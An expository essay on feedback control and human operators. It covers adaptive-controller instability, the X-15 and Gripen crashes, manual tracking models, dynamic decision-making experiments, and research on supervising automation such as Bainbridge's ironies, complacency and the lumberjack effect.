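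These calculations apply to small deviations. Actuators have a maximum force and speed, so if an unstable machine gets far enough from its target, no controller can bring it back. In a simulation of the X-29, small commands caused no trouble, but slightly larger ones drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed and the aircraft diverged. Actuator speed limits can also contribute to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections keep an aircraft swinging.

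### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs, so it seems well suited to machines whose models are inaccurate. One common type compares the machine's output with that of a reference model and adjusts its settings to reduce the difference. In the late 1970s, engineers proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain structural facts about the machine's dynamics, such as an upper limit on their complexity, but real machines always have some fast dynamics that their models leave out.

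*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulates what happens when that assumption fails. The simulated machine took about a second to respond. The designer's model left out heavily damped dynamics that were about 15 times faster and did not affect the machine's steady output. The controller had to hold the output at 2 despite an oscillating disturbance of size 0.5.

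With a disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, the system soon became unstable. At that frequency the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the oscillation. At 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting, and after several minutes the system became unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually made the system unstable.

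The drift comes from the rule for changing the settings. The controller multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds the result to a running total. If a disturbance puts the same oscillation into both the error and the signal, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the total keeps growing. An ordinary integrator, like the one in the internal model principle, stops changing once it has removed the error. This controller can't remove the error, so its settings grow until the neglected fast dynamics make the loop unstable.

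Rohrs and colleagues found that the drift occurs however small the disturbance is, and that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving this remaining disturbance makes the system last four times as long. An adaptive controller could run without trouble for a long time while drifting towards failure.

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher on adaptive control, offered a different explanation in a commentary on Rohrs and colleagues. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many combinations fit the data equally well, so even a small disturbance could shift the settings from one combination to another. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data," so he recommended using targets that vary slowly and by a large enough amount, or switching adaptation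 off when the data are uninformative.

The two explanations are compatible. Rohrs and colleagues also thought that strong, slow test signals could counteract the drift, but warned that the tolerance for error might still be very small. They recommended using adaptive controllers only with a safety net, such as a fixed controller already known to be stable, until someone solved the problem. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later gave a solution in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear machines when the controller can measure all their variables. Their solution keeps the adaptive settings within fixed limits, so the settings can't drift indefinitely.

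### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a strong effect during the return, so one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output and raised its gain, the strength of its corrections, when there were no signs of oscillation and lowered it when oscillation appeared.

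The MH-96 generally worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* describes tests at altitudes up to 108 kilometres, with air pressure on the moving aircraft ranging from almost nothing to about 90,000 newtons per square metre. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the other two X-15s, which had fixed-gain controllers. But the MH-96 kept its gain as high as possible, which by design left little gain margin.

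On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disrupted the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight while ground controllers told Adams that his heading was good.

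About four minutes after launch, Adams reported that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, but it was upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

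Dydek and colleagues blamed the crash largely on the adaptive controller's inability to cope with a sudden change in the aircraft. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and spun, and its controller oscillated. They thought the fault had changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96 couldn't find a suitable gain. However, the 80 percent loss was an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. They also concluded that the X-15 would have completed all of its roughly 200 flights safely with a modern adaptive controller, but a test with one assumed fault can't establish that.

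Later NASA investigators gave more weight to other causes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the electrical fault, and think the aircraft would very likely have survived if ground controllers had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared. But they attribute the final breakup to the MH-96, because its oscillations overloaded the structure. NASA already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

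The MH-96 could compensate for changes in air density by adjusting its gain, but this could not repair a faulty power supply or bring the aircraft out of a spin. In the final dive, the control surfaces were already moving at full speed and could not keep up with the controller's commands, yet it could still only raise or lower the gain. This failure differed from the slow drift in Rohrs's simulations, but in both cases the controller adapted using a signal that didn't indicate what was wrong.

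The X-15's pilot could disengage the adaptive system, a safety net of the kind Rohrs and colleagues later recommended. Adams was supposed to do so when he took manual control of the thrusters, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They also point out that he was dealing with several malfunctions at once under an extremely high workload.

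## How well people control machines directly

When a pilot takes over from an automatic controller, the pilot becomes part of the feedback loop, and engineers can measure the pilot's delay and the loop's stability margins. People control a machine well when it responds within a second or so, but they do much worse when their actions take weeks to have an effect, even if the system is far simpler than an aircraft.

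### Following a moving target

Two British researchers concluded before the Second World War that piloted flight was almost impossible to treat mathematically, because pilots change their habits when they change aircraft. Engineers later found a regularity in how pilots adapt. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes experiments in compensatory tracking, in which a person moves a small stick to keep an error near zero. The screen shows only this error, which is the gap between an unpredictably moving target and a machine's output.

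The machine is a simulation, so the experimenters can change what the stick does. The operator then changes how they use it:

| What the stick sets | What the operator's stick movements follow | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the output | The accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Speed of the output | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration of the output | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |

The first row comes from a less practised person and the last two from a professional flying instructor. The combined behaviour of person and machine is nearly the same in all three cases. When the stick sets position, the operator keeps a running total of the error, like the integrator that corrects a water bath's last half degree. When the stick sets speed, the machine does this adding, so the operator responds to the error alone. When the stick sets acceleration, the machine adds twice, and the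 operator compensates by responding to how fast the error is changing.

McRuer's crossover model describes the combination of person and machine with the formula

ω e^(−τs)/s.

So the output moves towards the target at a speed of ω, the crossover frequency, times the error τ seconds ago. The loop follows target movements much slower than ω and mostly misses faster ones. More exact measurements gave an ω of 4.75 radians per second and a delay τ of 0.18 seconds when the stick set speed, and 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds when it set acceleration.

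ω gives an estimate of how well someone will track a target. If the target's movements contain frequencies up to ωᵢ, the typical error is about 0.58 × ωᵢ/ω times the target's typical movement. If ω is 4.75 radians per second, the error is 12 percent of the movement when ωᵢ is 1 radian per second and 30 percent when it is 2.5. At much higher target frequencies, stronger corrections only add to the error, and operators respond by correcting less.

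The crossover model is accurate only for frequencies near ω, which is where accuracy matters for stability. McRuer and Krendel report that a pilot's responses to slow movements vary a lot from run to run, while responses near ω stay within a narrow band. If the machine is unstable, the variation almost disappears. So a skilled operator seems to be much more precise about the part of the machine's behaviour that could make the loop unstable than about the rest.

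### How much delay a person can afford

A loop becomes unstable when its corrections lag by half a cycle, or 180°, at the crossover frequency. The 1/s in the formula accounts for 90° of this, which leaves 90° for the delay. If ω is 3.5 radians per second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, the delay adds a lag of 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 radians, or about 60°. The remaining lag of about 30° is the phase margin.

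An extra delay of 0.15 seconds anywhere in the loop uses up the remaining 30° of margin. The pilot's corrections then sustain a pilot-induced oscillation, with each swing lasting about 1.8 seconds. The pilot can stop the oscillation by correcting more gently, because reducing ω to 2 restores a margin of 38° even with the same total delay of 0.45 seconds. But gentle corrections are hard to make near the ground, when the aircraft is swinging and seems to need more control.

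Because control surfaces have a maximum speed, a pilot who has made only small stick movements can encounter a sudden, unfamiliar delay when making larger ones. Suppose a surface can turn at 30° per second and the pilot moves the stick back and forth at 3.5 radians per second. If the movements command swings of 5° to either side, the surface needs a top speed of only 17.5° per second and keeps up. Swings of 20° would need 70° per second, so the surface is still moving one way when the pilot has already reversed the stick, and it falls about 0.24 seconds behind.

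### The Gripen crashes

Saab's JAS 39 Gripen is an unstable fighter that depends on a computer to fly. In February 1989, the first prototype began swinging from side to side as it came in to land, then tumbled along the ground. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived with a broken arm. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, investigators found that the control system and the pilot had come to counteract each other.

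Rådeström was also flying when a production Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigators' report, reconstructs the last seconds. As he came out of a tight left turn at about 300 km/h, he briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings and pushed it forward. After the aircraft rolled 20°, he moved the stick the other way, but the aircraft kept rolling to about 20° past level. While correcting this, he felt the nose rise unexpectedly and pushed the stick forward again. The aircraft began to swing in roll and pitch. After two swings he pulled the stick back, the nose rose far too high, and he ejected. The aircraft fell on a crowded island, where about 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

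SHK attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. Flight International reported that extreme stick movements could saturate the aircraft's computers, and that this and the limited speed of the control surfaces delayed the response and led to the oscillations. According to Australian Aviation, tests before the 1993 crash had already shown that extreme stick movements could cause a loss of control.

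Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because Rådeström had more than 4,300 hours of military flying, 115 of them in the Gripen, and had flown about 50 displays in it. His experience probably helped little because the aircraft had responded promptly in almost all of those hours. Saab added 11 software filters that limit the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed and remove the delay when the pilot suddenly reverses the stick.

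New aircraft still often have problems like the Gripen's, according to a workshop proposal by AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. AGARD attributes these problems to the power and responsiveness of modern control systems, which make those systems susceptible to delays and speed limits.

### The critical tracking task

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, directly measured the limit of an operator's control by having the operator stabilise a simulated machine that automatically became more and more unstable until the operator lost control. They found that the instability at that point depends mainly on the operator's effective delay.

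If a machine's deviations grow at a rate of λ per second, an operator who corrects in proportion to the error after a delay of τ seconds can stabilise it only if λ × τ is less than 1. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds therefore loses control when λ reaches 5 per second, which means a deviation doubles every 0.14 seconds. The X-29's deviations grew faster than that, so by this rough calculation nobody could have flown it without its computer.

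Because the task reduces performance to almost a single number, laboratories have used it to measure how heat, noise, alcohol, amphetamines, fatigue and long bed rest affect people. The limit also depends on the machine. The delay recorded for McRuer and Krendel's flying instructor fell from 0.14 to 0.07 seconds when the simulated machine became mildly unstable.

### The operator's internal model

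The crossover model describes what the person and machine do together but not how the person does it. The optimal control model, which Kleinman, Baron and Levison developed around 1970, also describes what happens inside the operator. *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) describes an operator who sees the display about 0.2 seconds late, with random errors that grow with the size of the signal. A Kalman filter uses a model of the vehicle to estimate the state the vehicle was in 0.2 seconds ago. A predictor then uses the same model and the operator's recent commands to estimate the vehicle's current state. The operator picks the stick movement that minimises a weighted total of squared errors and abrupt movements, and the muscles carry it out with a lag of about 0.1 seconds and further random error.

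Kleinman reports that the same values for delay, lag and noise worked for hovering, landing and aiming an anti-aircraft gun, with only the vehicle and the task changed. The predictions for the gun and for one type of landing matched the data well, though each comparison used only ten runs.

The optimal control model has two main weaknesses. It usually assumes that the operator's internal model matches the real vehicle exactly, so it describes experts but is of little use for describing people who misunderstand their machine. The analyst also has to choose how much weight the operator gives to each kind of error, and in complicated tasks may have to adjust the weights until the predictions fit. In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) object that the model has too many adjustable parameters for experiments to validate it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that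 people have an accurate internal model of the vehicle's dynamics.

Kleinman suggested how an operator might notice a wrong internal model. If the model is right, the differences between what the operator expects and what the display shows are patternless noise. A pattern in these differences means the model needs correcting, and he proposed that people learn by removing such patterns.

### What models of operators still miss

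The crossover model is still used, for example in *Embodied Supervision* (2024), as a simple stand-in for an automatic system that a person supervises. But Mulder and colleagues argue that the established theory covers "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". Unlike a driver, who can see the road ahead, the operator in compensatory tracking can't see what is coming. Tracking improves greatly when people can see ahead. In recent experiments, people mostly steered by a point on the target's path between 0.6 and 2 seconds ahead, which more than makes up for a delay of 0.3 seconds. Some also used a nearer point to follow quick movements.

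The established models also treat the operator as unchanging. Mulder and colleagues describe a test in which the operator's input at first roughly set the simulated machine's speed, then changed to roughly set its acceleration. The operator began responding more to the error's rate of change, as the crossover model predicts, but later than ideal and differently from run to run. Pilots need this kind of adaptation when something breaks, but Mulder and colleagues consider it poorly understood.

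Compensatory tracking is an exception, but it may be the right case for studying loss of control. Mulder and colleagues note that people under stress can fall back on reacting to the error alone, even when the display shows more. In an emergency, an expert who usually looks ahead may therefore have only the thin stability margins described by the crossover model.

### Control without explanation

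Slow systems give people more time to think. Kleinman observed that the crews of submarines and supertankers gather information for a long time, make a decision, and then wait to see what happens. He expected people managing an economy to do the same, but warned that it would be hard to find out what internal model they used.

Psychologists have since tested people on simulated factories, supply chains and towns. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked participants to manage a sugar factory. At each step the participant chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, in hundreds, and then saw how many tons the factory had produced. The goal was to keep output at 9,000 tons. The participants did not know the rule:

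output = 20 × workers − previous output,

plus or minus a random 1,000 tons, or nothing.

The second term makes the factory confusing. With 900 workers, an output of 9,000 tons stays the same apart from the random changes. But if the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and the manager keeps the workforce at 900, output alternates between 12,000 and 6,000. A good manager sets the workforce about halfway between the level that matches the last output and the level that matches the target. Berry and Broadbent counted any output within 1,000 tons of the target as a success. By that standard, someone who follows the halfway rule succeeds in about 25 of 30 attempts, while someone who chooses at random succeeds in three or four.

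With practice, participants controlled the factory better but got no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Explaining the factory to them improved their answers but not their control. Those who controlled it best tended to give worse answers.

There are explanations for this other than control without a model. Dienes and Fahey (1995), in *Role of Specific Instances in Controlling a Dynamic System*, found that participants did best in situations they had already met, as if they were looking up what had worked before. A list of past successes is enough to control the factory, but it doesn't help answer general questions about it. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) added that a good manager keeps output near the target, and so sees less of how the factory behaves at other levels. On either account, successful managers know little about the factory outside its normal range,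 much as Rådeström learned little about the Gripen's limits from the hours in which it responded promptly.

### Beer that is already on its way

John Sterman of MIT studied a system with longer delays in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). In his beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player receives orders from the customer below, ships beer, and orders more from the supplier above. Beer usually arrives about four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1 a week. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else changes.

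In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, teams' costs averaged about $2,000 over 36 weeks. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have kept costs to about $200. Customer demand had risen by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32, and teams went from large shortages to large surpluses.

The players mostly ordered sensibly for the stock they could see, but forgot what they had already ordered. Suppose a retailer is ten cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If the retailer orders ten extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, 40 extra cases will arrive in total. Sterman estimated that players on average took account of only about a third of the beer on its way to them. Afterwards, many blamed the customers and drew graphs showing wild fluctuations in demand that had not occurred.

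The predictor in the optimal control model keeps track of commands that have not yet taken effect, which these players failed to do. Pilots behave roughly as if they do this over a fifth of a second, but the players did not do it over a month, although they could have written their orders down. Part of the difference may be practice, since someone who tracks a target for two minutes with a delay of 0.3 seconds experiences 400 delays, while a 36-week beer game contains nine.

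### Running a town

In *Lohhausen* (1983), Dietrich Dörner and colleagues gave 48 people almost unlimited power over a simulated town for ten simulated years. The town had a few thousand inhabitants, a municipal watch factory and about 2,000 linked variables, too many for anyone to follow. The participants also had to decide for themselves what counted as the town's welfare.

Some towns prospered and others ran into debt and unemployment, and intelligence tests were little help in predicting which. Dörner found that successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and checked what their decisions had done. Unsuccessful ones jumped from one problem to another or got absorbed in a minor one, and often treated a measure as finished once they had ordered it. The experiment can't show whether these habits caused the failures, because a mayor whose town is collapsing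 also has more reason to jump between problems.

The size of the simulation made it realistic but hard to interpret, since a mayor could fail because of a side effect, a delay, a poor choice of goals or overload. Later researchers therefore turned to problems small enough to fit on a single graph.

### Stocks and flows

In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop in each of 30 minutes. Nearly everyone could say when the most customers entered and when the most left. Fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest, and about three in ten could say when it was emptiest.

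The shop fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest in the 13th minute, when the two lines cross. Many participants instead chose the moment when the gap between the lines was largest, which is when the shop was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. An operator who makes this mistake with a tank might relax as soon as the inflow starts to fall, though the water will keep rising until the inflow drops below the outflow.

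Participants at MIT made the error too, and it persisted when Cronin and colleagues replaced the graph with a bar chart, a table or text, used fewer numbers, or chose a more familiar setting. Yet operators in tracking experiments add up tracking errors through their hand movements several times a second. They can do this without working out the sum because the screen immediately shows whether their last movement was too large, whereas the shop problem gives no such feedback.

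### What practice and better displays change

In all these experiments, people's simplified models were mostly right about the immediate effect of an action. Players knew that ordering beer would bring beer, and sugar factory managers knew that more workers would make more sugar. The errors came from what the models left out: the last output, the orders on their way, and the difference between a level and a rate. Such a model is good enough if the result appears quickly and the operator can correct it, but dangerous when the operator makes several more decisions before the first result comes in.

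Practice helps in fast tasks. McRuer and Krendel report that training shortens operators' delays and lets them correct more strongly, though Mulder and colleagues describe 24 beginners whose skills were still developing slowly over 100 training runs in a simulator. In slow tasks, telling people how the system works is not enough for them to control it well. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, gave participants full information about a simulated inventory, but the participants' results still fell further behind the best possible ones as delays grew longer and side effects stronger. But Berry and Broadbent found that instruction improved control of their simulated factory if participants also had to explain each decision aloud as they made it.

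A better display can give operators information they lack, as seeing the road ahead does for a driver. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) let beer game players see everyone's stock. Orders then swung less, especially those of the distributor and the factory, but they still swung. Players still ordered too much even when they knew how customer demand would vary, so unpredictable demand could not explain this.

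## Supervising an automatic controller

Automatic controllers now make most of the moment-to-moment corrections in airliners, power stations and chemical plants, while people watch. This avoids the human delays that make fast control difficult, and it usually improves results. But people still have to take over when the controller fails, often suddenly and with little recent practice. In laboratory experiments, the more the automation had been doing, the worse people tended to perform when they took over. Tests with professional operators have not clearly confirmed that result.

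### A loop around a loop

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a computer measures the controlled system and corrects it, perhaps many times a second. In the outer loop, a person gives the computer its goals, watches the results and occasionally changes the instructions. In a heated water bath, the thermostat runs the inner loop, and the owner runs the outer loop by turning the dial and calling a repairer when the water goes cold.

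Sheridan listed five tasks for the supervisor: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Pilots, for example, plan a route and instruct the flight computer by entering it. In the air they monitor the aircraft and intervene if it leaves the route or the route no longer suits the weather, and afterwards they learn from what happened. Most of this work leaves time to think, but intervening may not, because it can put the supervisor into the inner loop, which runs at the machine's speed.

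Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described normal supervision as a search task. The supervisor knows roughly what each reading should be and scans the displays for one that is out of range. If one is, the supervisor must take active control again. Moray noted that there were several good models of manual control but no general theory of supervision, and very little direct research on it. He also quoted a warning from the engineer Jens Rasmussen that laboratory tasks have clear goals, low stakes and barely trained participants, while operators in real plants are highly trained, work out the detailed goals for themselves and choose their own strategies.

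### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater robots when nobody could build one that worked entirely on its own. They therefore set out ten levels between manual control and full automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers a list of options, recommends one, carries out its recommendation if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

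The move from approval to veto matters more than a single step on the scale suggests, because when the supervisor is distracted, a system that needs approval stops, while one that allows a veto carries on.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that designers can automate four stages of a task separately: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, an alarm for an abnormal pulse automates the first stage and a program that suggests a diagnosis automates the second. A program that picks the treatment automates the third, and an infusion pump automates the fourth. A hospital might use the diagnosis program but leave the choice of treatment to doctors.

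Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested a similar ten-level scale on 30 students. The students had to eliminate as many moving boxes as possible before they reached the centre of a screen, with too little time to eliminate them all. More boxes reached the centre under manual control than at any other level. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to devise strategies, so extra help from a computer can make people slower.

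### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument that automation can make an operator's job harder. She described designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. The operators also have to deal with the designers' mistakes.

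One of the remaining tasks is to watch for failures. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, which doesn't work well because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

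The operator's other task is to take over from the controller. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that without practice, an experienced operator becomes a beginner again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they do.

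Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants manually came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but a supervisor who has to act within a minute doesn't have time to do that.

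A more reliable controller gives operators even less practice at handling failures. If a controller fails once every five years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a failure about once in 25 years. The plant can still be safer overall. If a new controller fails half as often as the old one, but lack of practice raises the chance that a failure ends in an accident from 10 to 15 percent, the number of accidents falls by a quarter. Bainbridge identified a drawback of automation, which has to be weighed against the benefit in each case.

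### Judging decisions that nobody can follow

Bainbridge's last step concerns controllers that make better decisions than people. A computer can decide faster than an operator, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve the computer's decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

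Her conclusion is too strong if the supervisor can check results instead of decisions. The owner of a water bath doesn't need to follow the thermostat's switching, because a second thermometer shows whether the water is between 36 and 37°C. Supervision becomes impossible when a bad decision shows up in the essential variables only after it is too late to correct it, or when the supervisor can't tell a good result from a bad one.

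Even checking the results can mislead a supervisor, because a good controller hides faults. Suppose a bath's insulation slowly deteriorates in a room at 20°C. A controller with an integrator keeps the water at exactly 36.5°C by steadily increasing the heater's power. The heat loss can rise from 10 to 18 watts per degree, an increase of 80 percent, with no change in the water's temperature. Soon after that, the 300-watt heater reaches its maximum and the water begins to cool. The rising power would have revealed the fault earlier, so a supervisor has to monitor the controller's actions as well as the results.

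Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems look for unusual trends and "fail obviously". If an operator must check individual decisions, she thought the computer should make them at a speed and by a method the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. She saw no role for a human rescuer when failures develop within seconds, so the plant then needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

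Bainbridge also reported an experiment in which a computer's advice made results worse. The operators still worked out the decisions for themselves, so checking the computer's versions added to their work. The same extra work may have slowed Kaber and Endsley's students when the computer helped with strategy.

### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured how well people catch faults that automation misses. Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges.

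*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail for a similar experiment with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the automation always caught the same number, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. All 24 knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

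The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the group with constant automation caught significantly fewer of the faults the automation missed, while the group with changing automation soon caught more than 80 percent of them. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-automation group then improved but still did not catch up.

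Both halves had automation that was equally reliable on average, so the result can't be explained by people reasonably paying less attention to a device that seldom fails. People whose automation missed seven faults in every 16 were also no more alert than those whose automation missed two, although this comparison involved only about a dozen people and could easily have missed a real difference. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people form an early opinion of a device that behaves consistently and then stop revising it.

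The problem also depended on people having other work to do. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to watch the gauges detected the faults very efficiently, no matter how reliable the automation was. The automation missed faults far more often in these experiments than it would in a real cockpit, so this result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance even when the automation catches 99 percent of faults.

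### Losing track of the mode

A supervisor can pay close attention and still misunderstand what the controller is set to do. Many automatic systems have several modes, and the same instruction can have different effects in each. On some airliners, for example, pilots use the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. At 140 knots, a plane descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees loses about 820 feet a minute, while a setting of 3,300 feet a minute makes it descend about four times as fast. Endsley lists confusion between these settings as a possible cause of the 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg.

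Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. For instance, the autopilot switches from climbing to level flight when the aircraft reaches its chosen altitude. If an automatic system has five modes each for thrust, heading and altitude, and pilots can combine them freely, there are 125 combinations to keep track of. The supervisor therefore needs a model of the controller as well as the aircraft.

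In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested how well airline pilots understood their flight management system, the computer that follows the planned route. They gave the pilots a simulated flight with events designed to reveal gaps in their knowledge. The pilots could make the system work in ordinary situations, but many misunderstood it in ways that could matter in an unusual and urgent one. Routine flying doesn't test knowledge of unusual situations, just as sugar factory managers who kept output near its target learned little about other levels.

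Barshi writes that aviation still struggles to get pilots to switch in time from watching a control loop to being in it. He cites a 2024 paper in which Sidney Dekker and Woods describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Barshi argues that designers should at least remove the silence, because it leaves people without a signal that they need to step in.

### Taking over after a failure

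In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over from an automated system. An expert system helped participants with a navigation task and then failed, so they had to make the decisions themselves. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much awareness participants lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

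Later researchers called the broader pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The idea is that more automation improves results and reduces work while it functions, but makes things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means that results improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they worsened with every increase.

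| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

A negative number for workload is an improvement, because it means people had less to do. Results varied widely between experiments, which the averages don't show. Nine experiments tested performance after a failure, and in five of them performance was worse with more automation.

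The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses actions. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers who worry about people having to take over to keep them involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This advice seems sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks.

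### Does the trade-off apply to professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, think we can learn little about real plants from the evidence. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation helped airline pilots, hindered a group of military personnel, and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a complete failure, and the degree of automation had no effect there.

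In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. Their measured awareness of the situation rose rather than fell as automation increased. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

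Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the computer assistance kept working, and working assistance might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect.

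The objection about the valve is convincing. The simulator study gives some reason to think that automation won't harm a crew's response when something in the plant breaks, which is a common and important case, but it leaves open what happens when the automation itself breaks. The crews' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack effect, since they reported more of the difficulties expected from people who are out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance measures, but Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions were directly about the disputed effect.

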